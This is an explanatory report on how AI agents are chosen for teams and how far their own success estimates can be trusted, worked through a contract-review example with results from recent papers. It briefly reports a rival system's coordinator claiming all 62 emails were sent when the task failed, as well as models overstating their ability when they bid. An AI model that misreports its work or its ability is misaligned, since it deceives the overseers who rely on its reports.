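Other requirements become extra conditions. A budget caps the sum. If an agent lacks a permission it needs, or runs its servers outside the EU, the planner sets its *x*ᵢ to 0. If E cannot read the format that B returns, the planner can hire at most one of them (*x*_B + *x*_E ≤ 1). That condition rules out the $9 team and makes A and C the cheapest team. The planner needs facts about the agents to apply these conditions, and A2A cards omit many of them.

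Five agents can form 31 different teams, which a program can check instantly, but fifty can form about 10¹⁵. Finding the cheapest team that covers every task is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. When there are few tasks, though, the planner can go through the possible sets of tasks instead of the possible teams, and record the cheapest way to cover each set. Four tasks form only 16 sets, so 10,000 agents would take about 160,000 steps. Forty tasks form about 10¹² sets, which is too many. This method also stops working when some pairs of agents are incompatible, because the planner then has to track which agents it has chosen as well as which tasks they cover.

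Testing every team isn't a realistic alternative. *MALBO* (2025), a method for assigning language models to roles, notes that *M* models can fill *N* roles in *M*ᴺ ways, and that measuring one team means running the whole job. With ten candidates for each of the four tasks, the company would have 10,000 teams to test.

For larger problems, planners can use a greedy rule that repeatedly hires the agent with the lowest price per uncovered task. In the example, E comes first, at $1 for one task. D is next at $2, because A would cost $2.50 for each of its two tasks. B then covers both remaining tasks at $3 each, while A and C would each cover only one of them for $5. This gives the $9 team, which happens to be the best one.

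But if B charged $8, the greedy rule would still pick E, D and B, now for $11, and miss A and C at $10. If no agent can do more than *k* of the tasks, the greedy team costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* times as much as the cheapest one. This is because the planner could hire any agent in the cheapest team, at its price *c*, for *c*/*j* per task while *j* of its tasks are uncovered. Under the greedy rule, the planner therefore never pays more than *c*/*j* for the next of those tasks. Here *k* is 2, so the greedy team costs at most 50% more than the cheapest. This guarantee does not hold once some agents are incompatible.

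### Paying more for a reliable team

Now suppose that a correct review is worth $40 to the company and an incorrect one nothing. A and C complete each of their tasks correctly with probability 0.95, and the other agents with probability 0.90. If the review is correct only when every task is, and errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

A team's expected worth is then 40*R* minus its price.

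| Team | Price | Chance of a correct review | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | $10 | 0.95⁴ = 81.5% | $22.58 |
| D, B and E | $9 | 0.90⁴ = 65.6% | $17.24 |
| A and C, if A's true reliability is 0.70 | $10 | 0.70² × 0.95² = 44.2% | $7.69 |

The cheapest team is therefore the worse buy, provided the descriptions are accurate. This doesn't depend much on the $40 value. A and C break even when a correct review is worth $12.28, while D, B and E need $13.72, so A and C are worth hiring whenever the other team is.

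The case for choosing A and C depends on the accuracy of A's description. If A advertises a reliability of 0.95 but achieves only 0.70, the company loses $9.55 per contract compared with hiring D, B and E. The advantage of A and C disappears once A's true reliability falls below about 0.87.

The calculation also assumes that a wrong review has no value but does no harm. If the manager signs a bad contract because of a wrong review and the company loses $100 on average, A and C are worth only $4.03, and D, B and E are worth minus $17.15. If the cost of a mistake is unknown, the planner can use a threshold instead. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) describes two such rules. The planner can set a minimum accuracy and hire the cheapest team that meets it, or set a budget and hire the most accurate team within it. With a minimum accuracy of 80%, the planner would choose A and C, and with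 a budget of $9 it would have to choose D, B and E.

Multiplication is hard on long chains of tasks:

| Reliability per task | 4 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

For a whole chain to succeed nine times out of ten, each agent must be about 97.4% reliable if the chain has four tasks and 99.5% reliable if it has twenty. An agent that looks excellent on its card can therefore be inadequate in a long chain.

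The product rule is too pessimistic if later agents correct earlier mistakes, as when the policy-checking agent detects that an obligation has been assigned to the wrong party. It is also wrong if the agents' errors tend to coincide. The rule is useful for planning because the logarithm of a product is a sum. A program can add up −log *r* across the tasks, just as it adds up their prices, and look for a team that keeps both totals within set limits.

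### One program chooses the whole team

The most direct procedure is to give all the descriptions to one program that solves the covering problem. *BAMAS* (2025) does this for language models, using an integer program (an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers) to select models within a budget. Its weights ensure that one stronger model always counts for more than any affordable group of weaker ones. This is a strong assumption, since two modest specialists may well suit a job better than one general model.

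In PANDA, a system for connecting thousands of agents run by different organisations, no central service does the choosing. Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, let whichever agent receives a task assemble the team. It works in five steps:

1. The receiving agent takes the list of required capabilities from the user or works it out itself.
2. It looks up each capability in its own registry, which covers part of the network. A match is simply yes or no, based on identical wording or a sufficiently high similarity score.
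3. It builds either a dedicated team, in which every capability has its own agent, or a consolidated team, which has as few agents as possible.
4. It asks about twice as many candidates as it needs how many teams they are already in, and takes the least busy.
5. If a capability is still missing, it broadcasts a request, and any agent it trusts can join.

For the contract review, the cheapest dedicated team would be D, A, C and E at $13, with one task each. The consolidated team would be A and C. Dedicated teams can work on several tasks at once, but this helps little when each task depends on the result of the one before. Finding the smallest team is again a set cover problem, and PANDA uses a greedy rule for it. Even here the rule can miss the smallest team, because A, B and C each cover two tasks, and if it starts with B, it ends up with three agents instead of two.

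PANDA's matching leaves out price and reliability, so an agent that extracts obligations correctly 70% of the time counts as much as one that is correct 95% of the time.

PANDA's method for replacing members is more developed. Agents ping each other regularly. If one doesn't answer, the agent that pinged it asks several others to try, and the network drops the silent agent if they get no answer either. The team then gives the unfinished task to a spare member with the same capability, if it has one. Otherwise it searches the registry for a replacement, and broadcasts a request if that fails. The team doesn't repeat completed tasks, so if B crashed during the policy check, the company wouldn't have to pay for another translation.

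Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA against three earlier multi-agent systems on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia pages. Each system had ten worker agents running on GPT-5.4-mini and answered 200 questions, five at a time. In one condition every agent could read all the pages, and in the other each agent could read only one half of them. They ran PANDA with three team structures: a star with a coordinator in the middle, a chain, and a mesh in which members vote on a plan.

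| System | Exact answers, all pages | Exact answers, split pages | Total time, split pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 42.5% | 25.5% | 1,182 s |
| AgentNet | 67.5% | 43.5% | 1,588 s |
| Internet of Agents | 72.5% | 62.0% | 3,949 s |
| PANDA, star | 66.5% | 45.5% | 595 s |
| PANDA, chain | 64.5% | 47.0% | 453 s |
| PANDA, mesh | 70.0% | 56.0% | 1,038 s |

No single version achieved both the state-of-the-art accuracy and the efficiency gain of up to eight times that the abstract claims. On the split pages, the chain was more than eight times as fast as Internet of Agents, but only 47.0% of its answers were exact, compared with 62.0% for Internet of Agents. The mesh came closer to Internet of Agents in accuracy and was about four times as fast.

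The replacement procedure made a much bigger difference. When the researchers crashed at least one agent during every task, the three baselines completed no tasks, while PANDA completed all of them, though not always correctly. In another test, one agent always returned an unrelated search result. With split pages, PANDA got between 49.5% and 54.0% of answers exactly right, compared with 22.5% for the best baseline. But an agent that always returns something irrelevant is easy to notice. Agent A with a true reliability of 0.70 would return plausible work every time, so PANDA would probably keep it.

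Assembling a team took milliseconds, even in very large simulated networks. But the workers in the accuracy tests all ran on the same model, so those tests didn't measure how well PANDA chooses between good and bad agents.

### Announcing the work and taking bids

Under the Contract Net, the planner leaves it to the agents to put themselves forward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts Smith's protocol to language-model agents:

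1. The planner sends the candidates a description of the task, the criteria for judging bids and a deadline, which is ten seconds in the guide's sample code.
2. Each agent compares the task with its own capabilities and replies with the time it would need, the resources it would use and how confident it is.
3. The planner accepts the best bid, or several bids if parts of the work can run in parallel.
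4. The winner does the work and reports the result.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) notes that the protocol assumes the planner can already reach the contractors and doesn't cover how to find them. The planner could sensibly search a registry for perhaps twenty candidates and announce the job only to them.

A bid is specific to the job, so Contract Checker's bid could take into account that this contract is poorly scanned and has 55 pages and two annexes, and that the agent is busy until four o'clock. *COALESCE* (2025), a framework in which agents outsource tasks to each other, warns that bids are harder to compare when skills are qualitative and results uncertain. The confidence figure is also only the agent's own estimate. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) criticises the original protocol for having no way to verify the capabilities behind a bid.

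The order of the awards affects the price too. Suppose the planner announces the four tasks one after another and always takes the lowest bid. D wins the translation at $2, A the extraction at $5 and C the policy check at $5. C then offers to write the summary for free, which beats E's $1. The total is $12, and the company has paid D for a translation that A would have included in its fee. To find the $9 team, the planner has to announce all the tasks together, accept bids on bundles and choose among the combinations, which is the same covering problem with bids in place of published descriptions.

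### A language model picks the members

A planner can also hand the descriptions to a language model and ask it who should be on the team. In EvoTeam, the model doesn't start from nothing each time, because the system keeps a library of teams that have worked before. Each entry has a description of the kind of collaboration it suits and a roster of candidate agents. Cao, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTeam*, divide the procedure among several prompted roles:

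1. A selector reads the new task and looks for a suitable team in the library. A shared subject is not enough, since the task must need a similar division of work.
2. If nothing suits, a composer puts together a provisional roster from the full pool of agents.
3. A "chairman" recruits the smallest sufficient group from the roster, splits the task and assigns the parts, using profiles of each agent's expertise and reliability.
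4. The members do the work. Rules specific to that team guide what they pass to each other.
5. Afterwards, the system reviews the records and may change the roster, the rules or an agent's stored skills. It adds a provisional team to the library if the team looks reusable.

A rule might require the agent that extracts obligations to send the clause number with each one, so that the next agent can check it. One case in the paper was to send individual emails to 62 students. A rival system's coordinator reported that all 62 had gone out, but the task failed the benchmark's email check, and nobody had examined the text of the messages. EvoTeam completed the same task, then added a rule requiring the verifier to compare every message's recipient, subject and required contents with an independently rebuilt list.

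The researchers tested EvoTeam on web research (GAIA), programming in large codebases (LoCoBench), office work with software tools (LOCA-Bench) and software maintenance (BeyondSWE). They let it adapt on 116 practice tasks from all four benchmarks, then froze it and tested it on 838 others. All the systems used GPT-5.6-Luna, and the scores are averages over three runs. Of the seven baselines, the single agent, the fixed team and OWL (another team with a set structure) had no practice tasks. The other four adapted through practice. Meta-Team, ReCreate and Skill-MAS learned from experience, and AgentSquare searched for a good agent design.

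| Test | Single agent | Fixed team | Meta-Team | EvoTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 64.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| LoCoBench, new features | 56.0 | 61.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| LoCoBench, refactoring | 53.1 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| LOCA-Bench | 37.5 | 49.2 | 58.3 | 67.1 |
| BeyondSWE, dependency migration | 34.8 | 29.8 | 38.0 | 40.5 |
| BeyondSWE, several repositories | 37.2 | 38.3 | 40.6 | 41.7 |
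| Average | 47.1 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 59.6 |

After practising on the same mixture of tasks, ReCreate averaged 49.4 and Skill-MAS 41.3. OWL averaged 43.8, below the single agent. AgentSquare practised on each benchmark separately and reached 47.7. Separate practice raised Meta-Team's score to 58.3, close to EvoTeam's 58.9. The main advantage of EvoTeam's library therefore seems to be that it keeps lessons from different kinds of work apart.

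Cao and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure how much of the gain comes from choosing the right members. Choosing a team for the task added 6.0 points on GAIA and 2.5 on LOCA-Bench, while the learned rules for working together added 10.0 and 8.75. Without the rules, EvoTeam would therefore score 67 on GAIA, better than the single agent but worse than the fixed team. On dependency migration, the version without chosen teams or rules did slightly better than the version with chosen teams alone. Choosing suitable members helps, but on these tests it usually mattered less than how the members passed work to each other.

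Most of what the system learned carried over to a different model. When used with GPT-5.6-Luna, teams and rules developed with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 77 on GAIA, compared with 78 for those developed with GPT-5.6-Luna. This is encouraging for a company whose providers may replace models without notice.

Choosing a team from EvoTeam's pool is easier than choosing one from an open registry. EvoTeam's agents are roles within one system, such as a context analyst, an implementer and a verifier, and their profiles come from the system's own records. A planner using an open registry has no such records of the agents and no assurance that their cards are truthful.

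### When members would rather leave

So far the agents have had no say in which team they join. Suppose A accepts the company's $5, and another planner then offers it $7 for the same hour. If A can cancel without penalty, it will probably take the second offer. The company could match that offer, because its team with A at $7 would still be worth $20.58, compared with $17.24 for D, B and E. It could pay A up to about $10.34 before the other team became the better choice.

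Economists study such situations as hedonic games, in which each player cares only about who else is in its own group. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) traces the idea to Drèze and Greenberg in 1980. A division of agents into teams can be stable in several ways:

- It is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another existing team or work alone.
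- It is individually stable if no agent can gain by moving without making somebody in the team it joins worse off.
- It is core-stable if no group of agents could leave together, form a new team and all be better off.

There may be no Nash-stable division. For example, suppose a strong agent prefers to work alone and a weak one prefers to work with it. If they are together, the strong agent wants to leave, and if they are apart, the weak agent wants to join. Keeping them apart is still individually stable, because the strong agent would object to the weak one joining. *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024) also describes contractual Nash stability, under which an agent may not leave if that would hurt its present team. Keeping the two together is stable under that rule. A marketplace can therefore often get stability by changing who has to agree to a move, for example through cancellation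 terms in the agents' commitments.

Even a Nash-stable division can break up if agents coordinate. If A and C are in separate teams, neither may gain by joining the other's team and splitting the fee three ways, but both may gain by leaving together and taking the contract review as a pair.

Finding a Nash-stable division is NP-hard in general, but checking one is much easier because the planner only has to ask each agent whether it would prefer any of the alternatives. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) puts the number of questions at about 30 for six agents. It also emphasises consistency, because an agent that gives different answers to the same question may join and leave the same team repeatedly.

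The test used two agents each on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all 2024 models. The agents took turns deciding whether to stay in their group or move, for up to 30 rounds. With an ordinary prompt, 41.8% of the runs ended in a Nash-stable division. General step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that asked the agents to consider skills, gaps, expected results and coordination overhead raised it to 73.2%.

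These rates call for caution. Under the paper's formula, a group's value is the average of its best score in each skill, minus a penalty that grows with its size, and the members share the value equally. Each of the six agents would then get more than 0.5 on its own and no more than about 0.2 in any group, so the only stable outcome would be for all six to work alone. But the researchers checked stability by asking the agents, so the 73.2% measures how often the models stopped choosing to move, whether or not they had good reasons to stay. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) adds to the doubt by reporting the same two rates, 73.2% and 58.4%, for groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents instead of six.

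The problem may hardly arise for many software agents, because they can work for several teams at once, as PANDA's do. It matters when capacity is scarce, for example when a provider limits how many requests its agent accepts per hour.

### Whether to assemble a team at all

If a single agent could do the whole review, the planner wouldn't need to assemble a team. If that agent charged $8, it would need a reliability of only about 93.5% per task to be worth as much as A and C.

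There is a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from what each agent gets to read. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read and *M* the messages that members of a team pass on. Since the team produces *M* from *C*, the data processing inequality from information theory gives

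*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Passing on a message can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. If the extraction agent omits a penalty clause, the summarising agent cannot recover it from the list of obligations, whereas an agent with the whole contract could.

The researchers compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. They used four models from three families and gave the single agent and each team the same limit on reasoning tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct and the teams between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6%, and three of the five kinds of team came within a percentage point of that. Teams did better on average only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

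Teams did better in some cases. On the harder question set, two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents that debated each other beat the single agent by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. A team working in sequence was also clearly better than one agent when 70% of the text's tokens were replaced with random ones, although at 30% the single agent still led. Tran and Kiela cite Kim and colleagues, who found that when computation is equal, teams help mainly with weaker models or harder problems, and that the benefit shrinks or reverses as models improve.

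This is good evidence against splitting up a reasoning problem that one agent could handle, but it doesn't settle whether the contract review needs a team. The questions involved only text and no tools. More importantly, the inequality assumes that everything in the messages comes from material the single agent could read. If only the policy-checking agent can read the company's policy database, its message contains information that no other agent has, and the theorem no longer applies. Differences in tools, private data and permissions are therefore better reasons to form a team than wanting several opinions.

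EvoTeam's results seem to favour teams more, perhaps because its tasks required tools and long sequences of actions. Even without practice, the fixed team beat the single agent by five points on average. But the systems had the same spending limit, not necessarily the same spending, so the team may have used more computation. The single agent also could not learn from the 116 practice tasks, so the 12.5-point gap between it and EvoTeam is hard to interpret.

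*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* proposes a fairer test for teams that mix two models. Suppose a team that uses only a cheap model gets 60% of tasks right at $1 per task, and one that uses only an expensive model gets 80% right at $5. A mixed team costs $2 per task. For the same average cost, a company could send three quarters of its tasks to the cheap team and one quarter to the expensive one, and get 65% right. The mixed team is worth having only if it does better than 65%.

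A company that reviews similar contracts every week has another reason to choose a team once and keep it, which is that it can spread the cost of testing over many reviews. Testing A and C on 100 old contracts would cost $1,000 in fees. That is $1 per review over 1,000 reviews, but $20 per review over 50, which is most of the $22.58 that a review is worth. If a planner assembled a new team for every contract, the test would cost far more than the review is worth.

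## How far agents' own estimates of their ability can be trusted

Testing a newly assembled team can cost more than the job is worth, but asking each agent to estimate its chance of success costs almost nothing. If these estimates were accurate, they could supply the reliability figure that A2A cards lack. But an agent's estimate can be far too high, and a provider that copies it onto a card will then overstate the agent's ability without meaning to deceive anyone.

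*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) calls the quantity P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", and defines it as

P(IS) = P(an agent on model *M* succeeds at task *t* | *I*)

where *I* is the information available at the time, such as the task description or a half-finished piece of work. A planner choosing a team needs the estimate before work starts, when *I* is usually no more than the description of the task.

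### Measuring calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its observed success rates. Suppose Contract Checker estimates its chance of success on each of ten contracts, giving 0.9 for the five that look easy and 0.6 for the other five.

| Stated probability | Contracts | Correct | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

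On average, the agent gives itself a 75% chance of success but succeeds 60% of the time, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed success rates, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Here, two groups each contain half the forecasts and have gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

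The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Each success at 0.9 adds 0.01, and the failure adds 0.81. Each success at 0.6 adds 0.16, and each failure adds 0.36. The total over the ten forecasts is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

Now suppose another program ignores the contracts and states 0.6 every time. Its ECE is zero because it is right about the average, but its Brier score is 0.24, worse than Contract Checker's. Contract Checker's forecasts are too high, but they distinguish the easier contracts from the harder ones. Brier skill measures this advantage over a constant forecast:

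skill = 1 − 0.225/0.24 ≈ +0.06

A negative skill means that the planner would do better to ignore the agent's forecasts and use its average success rate.

### Overconfidence before the work starts

Most evidence shows that agents are overconfident when they predict their own success before attempting a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

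Small models seem to be worse at estimating their own ability. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B by 22 and 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so the overestimates grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. This is a problem for a planner that has to keep costs down, because the cheapest agents probably run on small models.

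### Six models forecast their own success

In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) found that some of the models' estimates were too high and others too low. They gave six models 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects with tests to check each fix. Before each attempt, the model estimated its probability of success and the number of tokens it would use.

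| Model | Pass rate | Mean stated confidence | Tokens used (thousands) | Tokens expected (thousands) | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 56.0 | 1.8 | −0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 35.8 | 14.8 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 53.1 | 18.3 | +0.018 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | 4.0 | 2.6 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 25.0 | 2.9 | −0.195 |
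| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | 28.3 | 2.6 | −0.305 |

Pass rates ranged from 75.3% to 80.6%, while mean confidence ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%. Gemini's mean confidence was almost 30 points higher than GPT-5.2's, although both passed 80.6% of the tasks. A planner that ranked these agents by stated confidence would therefore learn very little about which is best. Only the two Claude models had positive skill, and it was small.

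Five of the six models were underconfident on average, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. This may be because the models did not know what tools they would have. The prompt gave them the task and the commands for testing the repair, and asked whether they could complete the task in one attempt. In the actual runs they could use a command line, run the tests and revise their work. When Fradkin and Krishnan made GPT-5.2 submit a single patch per attempt without these tools, it solved 48% of a 50-task subset in up to two attempts, compared with 74% with the full tools. Its forecast of 63% lies between the two, so it may have been reasonable given that the model had to guess the set-up. A planner that asks an agent for an estimate should therefore specify the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts.

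All six models underestimated their token use, by factors ranging from 1.5 for GPT-5.2-pro to about 31 for Gemini. Fradkin and Krishnan report the median ratio of estimated to actual tokens as 0.02 in one place and 0.19 in another. The table fits 0.19 better, but with either ratio, an agent that priced its work from its own estimate would charge far too little.

### How a wrong estimate changes a bid

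Errors in confidence also affect prices. Suppose an agent receives a payment *b* if it succeeds, pays a penalty *F* if it fails, and spends *c* on tokens either way. With probability of success *p*, it breaks even when *pb* − *F*(1 − *p*) − *c* = 0, so its lowest sensible bid is

*b* = (*c* + *F*(1 − *p*)) / *p*

If a job costs $0.20 to attempt and the penalty for failure is $2, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and knows it should bid (0.20 + 0.40)/0.80 = $0.75. If it believes its success rate is 93%, it bids (0.20 + 0.14)/0.93, or about $0.37, which is half the bid of an equally good competitor that knows its own success rate. If its payment equals its bid, it then loses about $0.31 per job on average. If it believes its success rate is only 63%, it bids $1.49 and probably gets no work.

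Fradkin and Krishnan computed bids in this way from the models' forecasts. In each simulated auction, one model bid against a maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1. If the bid was no higher than the maximum, the model got the job and was paid the maximum. Since the bid doesn't affect the amount paid, the best strategy is to bid the break-even price.

With a $2 penalty, a model that puts its probability of success below two thirds has a break-even price above $1 even if its tokens are free, so it cannot win. This largely explains why GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of its auctions and GPT-5.2-pro 5.3%, compared with 28.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 84.6% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task, but would have earned $0.385 with advance information about which tasks it could solve.

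Gemini had the highest reported profit, $0.303 per task, despite its overconfidence. That figure is hard to reconcile with the simulation's rules. If Gemini failed as often on the jobs it won as it did overall, it would have received about $0.39 per task in payments and lost about $0.33 in penalties, leaving less than $0.10. The simulation may not have charged the full penalty, so the result is weak evidence that overconfidence is profitable.

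### What a record of past performance adds

In a follow-up test, the prompt began with a short record of the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average stated confidence and how far it usually underestimated its token use. If there was enough data, the record included separate figures for the task's software project. For one SymPy task, the record showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had passed 81.5% of the other 92 tasks with an average stated confidence of 76.6%. On the 21 other SymPy tasks, it had passed 85.7% with an average stated confidence of only 68.0%.

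With the record, the six models' average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual pass rate of 79.0%. ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.062 and the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.169. The combined Brier skill rose from −0.107 to −0.022, but it was still slightly negative, meaning that a program that stated 79% for every task would have done better. The record mainly corrected the average forecast, and the models seem to have added little knowledge of their own about which tasks they would fail. Average profit in the simulated auctions barely changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task.

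Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a small live market in which the six models submitted bids and the best-scoring bidder did the work. The market solved 23 of 50 tasks, or 28 when the bidders had a record of their past performance. A single model that assigned the work centrally solved 27. These differences are too small to rank the methods, since two runs of the market under nominally the same conditions solved 29 and 23 tasks. The researchers attribute most of that drop to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more of the work and did it badly.

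### Correcting the bids before comparing them

A planner can correct an agent's new forecasts itself if it has enough past forecasts with known outcomes. In the example with ten contracts, it would read 0.9 from Contract Checker as 0.8, and 0.6 as 0.4. On the same contracts, this would lower the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20. The correction matters most when the planner compares agents whose forecasts are off by different amounts. Without it, the planner would choose an agent that states 0.95 and succeeds 70% of the time over one that states 0.85 and succeeds 80% of the time.

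*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) presents an auction that corrects models' stated confidence before assigning tasks. The system groups past tasks by similarity and learns how stated confidence relates to actual success in each group. When a new task arrives, each model states its confidence, the system applies the correction for similar tasks, and the model with the best combination of corrected confidence and cost gets the task. The correction reduced expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, from 0.222 to 0.023 for Grok 4.1, but only from 0.182 to 0.100 for Qwen3-VL, which also handles images.

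The researchers ran the auction with and without the correction, using two models on each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One model alone | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
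| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks. It used extra queries and then gave work to the wrong model. With corrected confidence, it beat the single model on all five.

Some of these gains are weaker than they look. The two auctions differ by a single problem on AIME, which has only 30. The 71.9% on MMLU-Pro seems to include a further adjustment that used the correct answers to questions the system had already attempted. Without that feedback, which a planner will rarely have for contracts, the figure is 70.7%.

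How well the correction works also depends on its training data. The largest gain was on SPIQA, and the training data included other questions from that benchmark. On SciCode, the corrected auction beat the single model by only 0.2 points, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to training the correction on competitive programming instead of scientific code. The company would probably need a record of Contract Checker's forecasts on supply contracts, since its forecasts on other kinds of document could be wrong in a different way.

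### When the work goes to the wrong reviewer

Even a well-calibrated agent can be the wrong one to choose. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company reviewing a software contract worth $180,000 a year. An orchestrator, which acts as the planner, chooses among a legal, a commercial and a generalist reviewer based on their self-reported abilities, then passes a summary of the chosen review to an approval agent. In each run, all five agents use the same model.

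Three clauses in the contract break company policy. The most important one lets subcontractors handle data in any country, subject to "commercially reasonable safeguards". Only the legal reviewer can open the policy database that shows why this harmless-looking wording is a problem.

Ten models each ran eight versions of the experiment three times, for 240 runs. In 149 of them (62.1%, 95% interval 55.8% to 68.0%), the orchestrator sent the contract to a reviewer without access to the policy. The rate ranged from 16.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.7% for Mistral Large 3. The generalist received 57.1% of the contracts and scored an average of 0.35 out of 1 for detecting the important clause. The legal reviewer scored 0.84 but received only 37.9% of the contracts.

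To check the self-ratings, Ma and colleagues had every reviewer examine the contract alone. They converted ratings of low, medium and high into 0.33, 0.66 and 1.00, and subtracted the reviewer's average score on the three clauses. The commercial reviewer overrated itself most, by 0.148. The generalist's gap was −0.001, so on average its ratings almost matched its scores. These gaps are rough because there are only three possible ratings, and even a reviewer that detected nothing could not rate itself below 0.33.

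The generalist therefore rated its ability about right, yet it received most of the work it was unsuited to. Its rating described its performance across all three clauses, but the decision depended on whether it could open one database. Access to a database is a property that a planner could have checked with a single question.

The 62.1% figure is also weak evidence of how often ordinary companies would make this mistake, because the researchers wrote the roles to differ in confidence. They instructed the legal reviewer to hedge, quote a turnaround of several days and mention a backlog, and gave the generalist incentives to take on work and act quickly. The orchestrator had a twelve-hour deadline, a record of missing an earlier one and little budget left for specialists, so its choice of the generalist was partly a response to the deadline.

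The effect of removing the time pressure supports this. In the baseline version, the orchestrator chose a reviewer without the policy in 23 of 30 runs. Relaxing the deadline in its instructions cut this to 6 of 30 runs, a fall of 56.7 percentage points (95% interval: 40.0 to 73.3). The average score for detecting the important clause rose by 33.3 points.

Giving the orchestrator a registry of attested capabilities, written as ordinary text, reduced misrouting by 23.3 percentage points, to 16 of 30 runs. A rough 95% interval, which treats the runs as independent, ranges from a fall of 47 points to no change. Even with outside evidence about who was competent, the orchestrator chose the wrong reviewer about half the time when the deadline was tight.

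When reviewers bid competitively and could revise their bids once, misrouting fell by 16.7 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 40.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so it is unclear whether bidding improved the choice of reviewer. The generalist's wording became more assertive in 12 of the 30 runs and less assertive in 7.

Ma and colleagues also tested a fix that adds a check before signing and leaves the routing unchanged. The approval agent can authorise a signature only with evidence that a real legal review of that contract covered every important topic. In all 20 new runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, it escalated the faulty contract instead of signing it.

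This is encouraging but weak evidence. In only 6 of the original experiment's 240 runs was a contract approved after the review missed the risk and the summary left it out. At that rate, 20 runs without any repair would contain no such case about 60% of the time. All 20 contracts were faulty, so the test couldn't show whether the check would delay sound ones. The design is still sensible because it relies on evidence about the work instead of the reviewer's confidence.

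### When the model changes behind the description

A record of past forecasts describes the agent that made them. If Contract Checker's provider replaces the underlying model without updating the card, both the published reliability and the planner's correction may become wrong. This is called drift, and it can happen even when the provider expects the new model to be better.

In MarketBench, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same pass rate, but GPT-5.2 understated its success by 17 percentage points and Gemini overstated it by 12. A planner that had learned to add 17 points to the forecasts of an agent running on GPT-5.2 would make those forecasts worse if the provider switched the agent to Gemini, even though the agent's success rate would stay the same. The planner would add 17 points to forecasts that already averaged 93%, when it should subtract 12.

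An agent's ability can also change while its model stays the same. GPT-5.2's score on the same 50 tasks fell from 74% to 48% because its tools and working conditions were different, so a description that correctly names the model can still leave out a large loss of ability.

Agora has a method for following such changes. After each task with a known outcome, it can update two numbers, α and β, that turn the existing estimate *p* into a new one:

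new estimate = σ(α × logit(*p*) + β)

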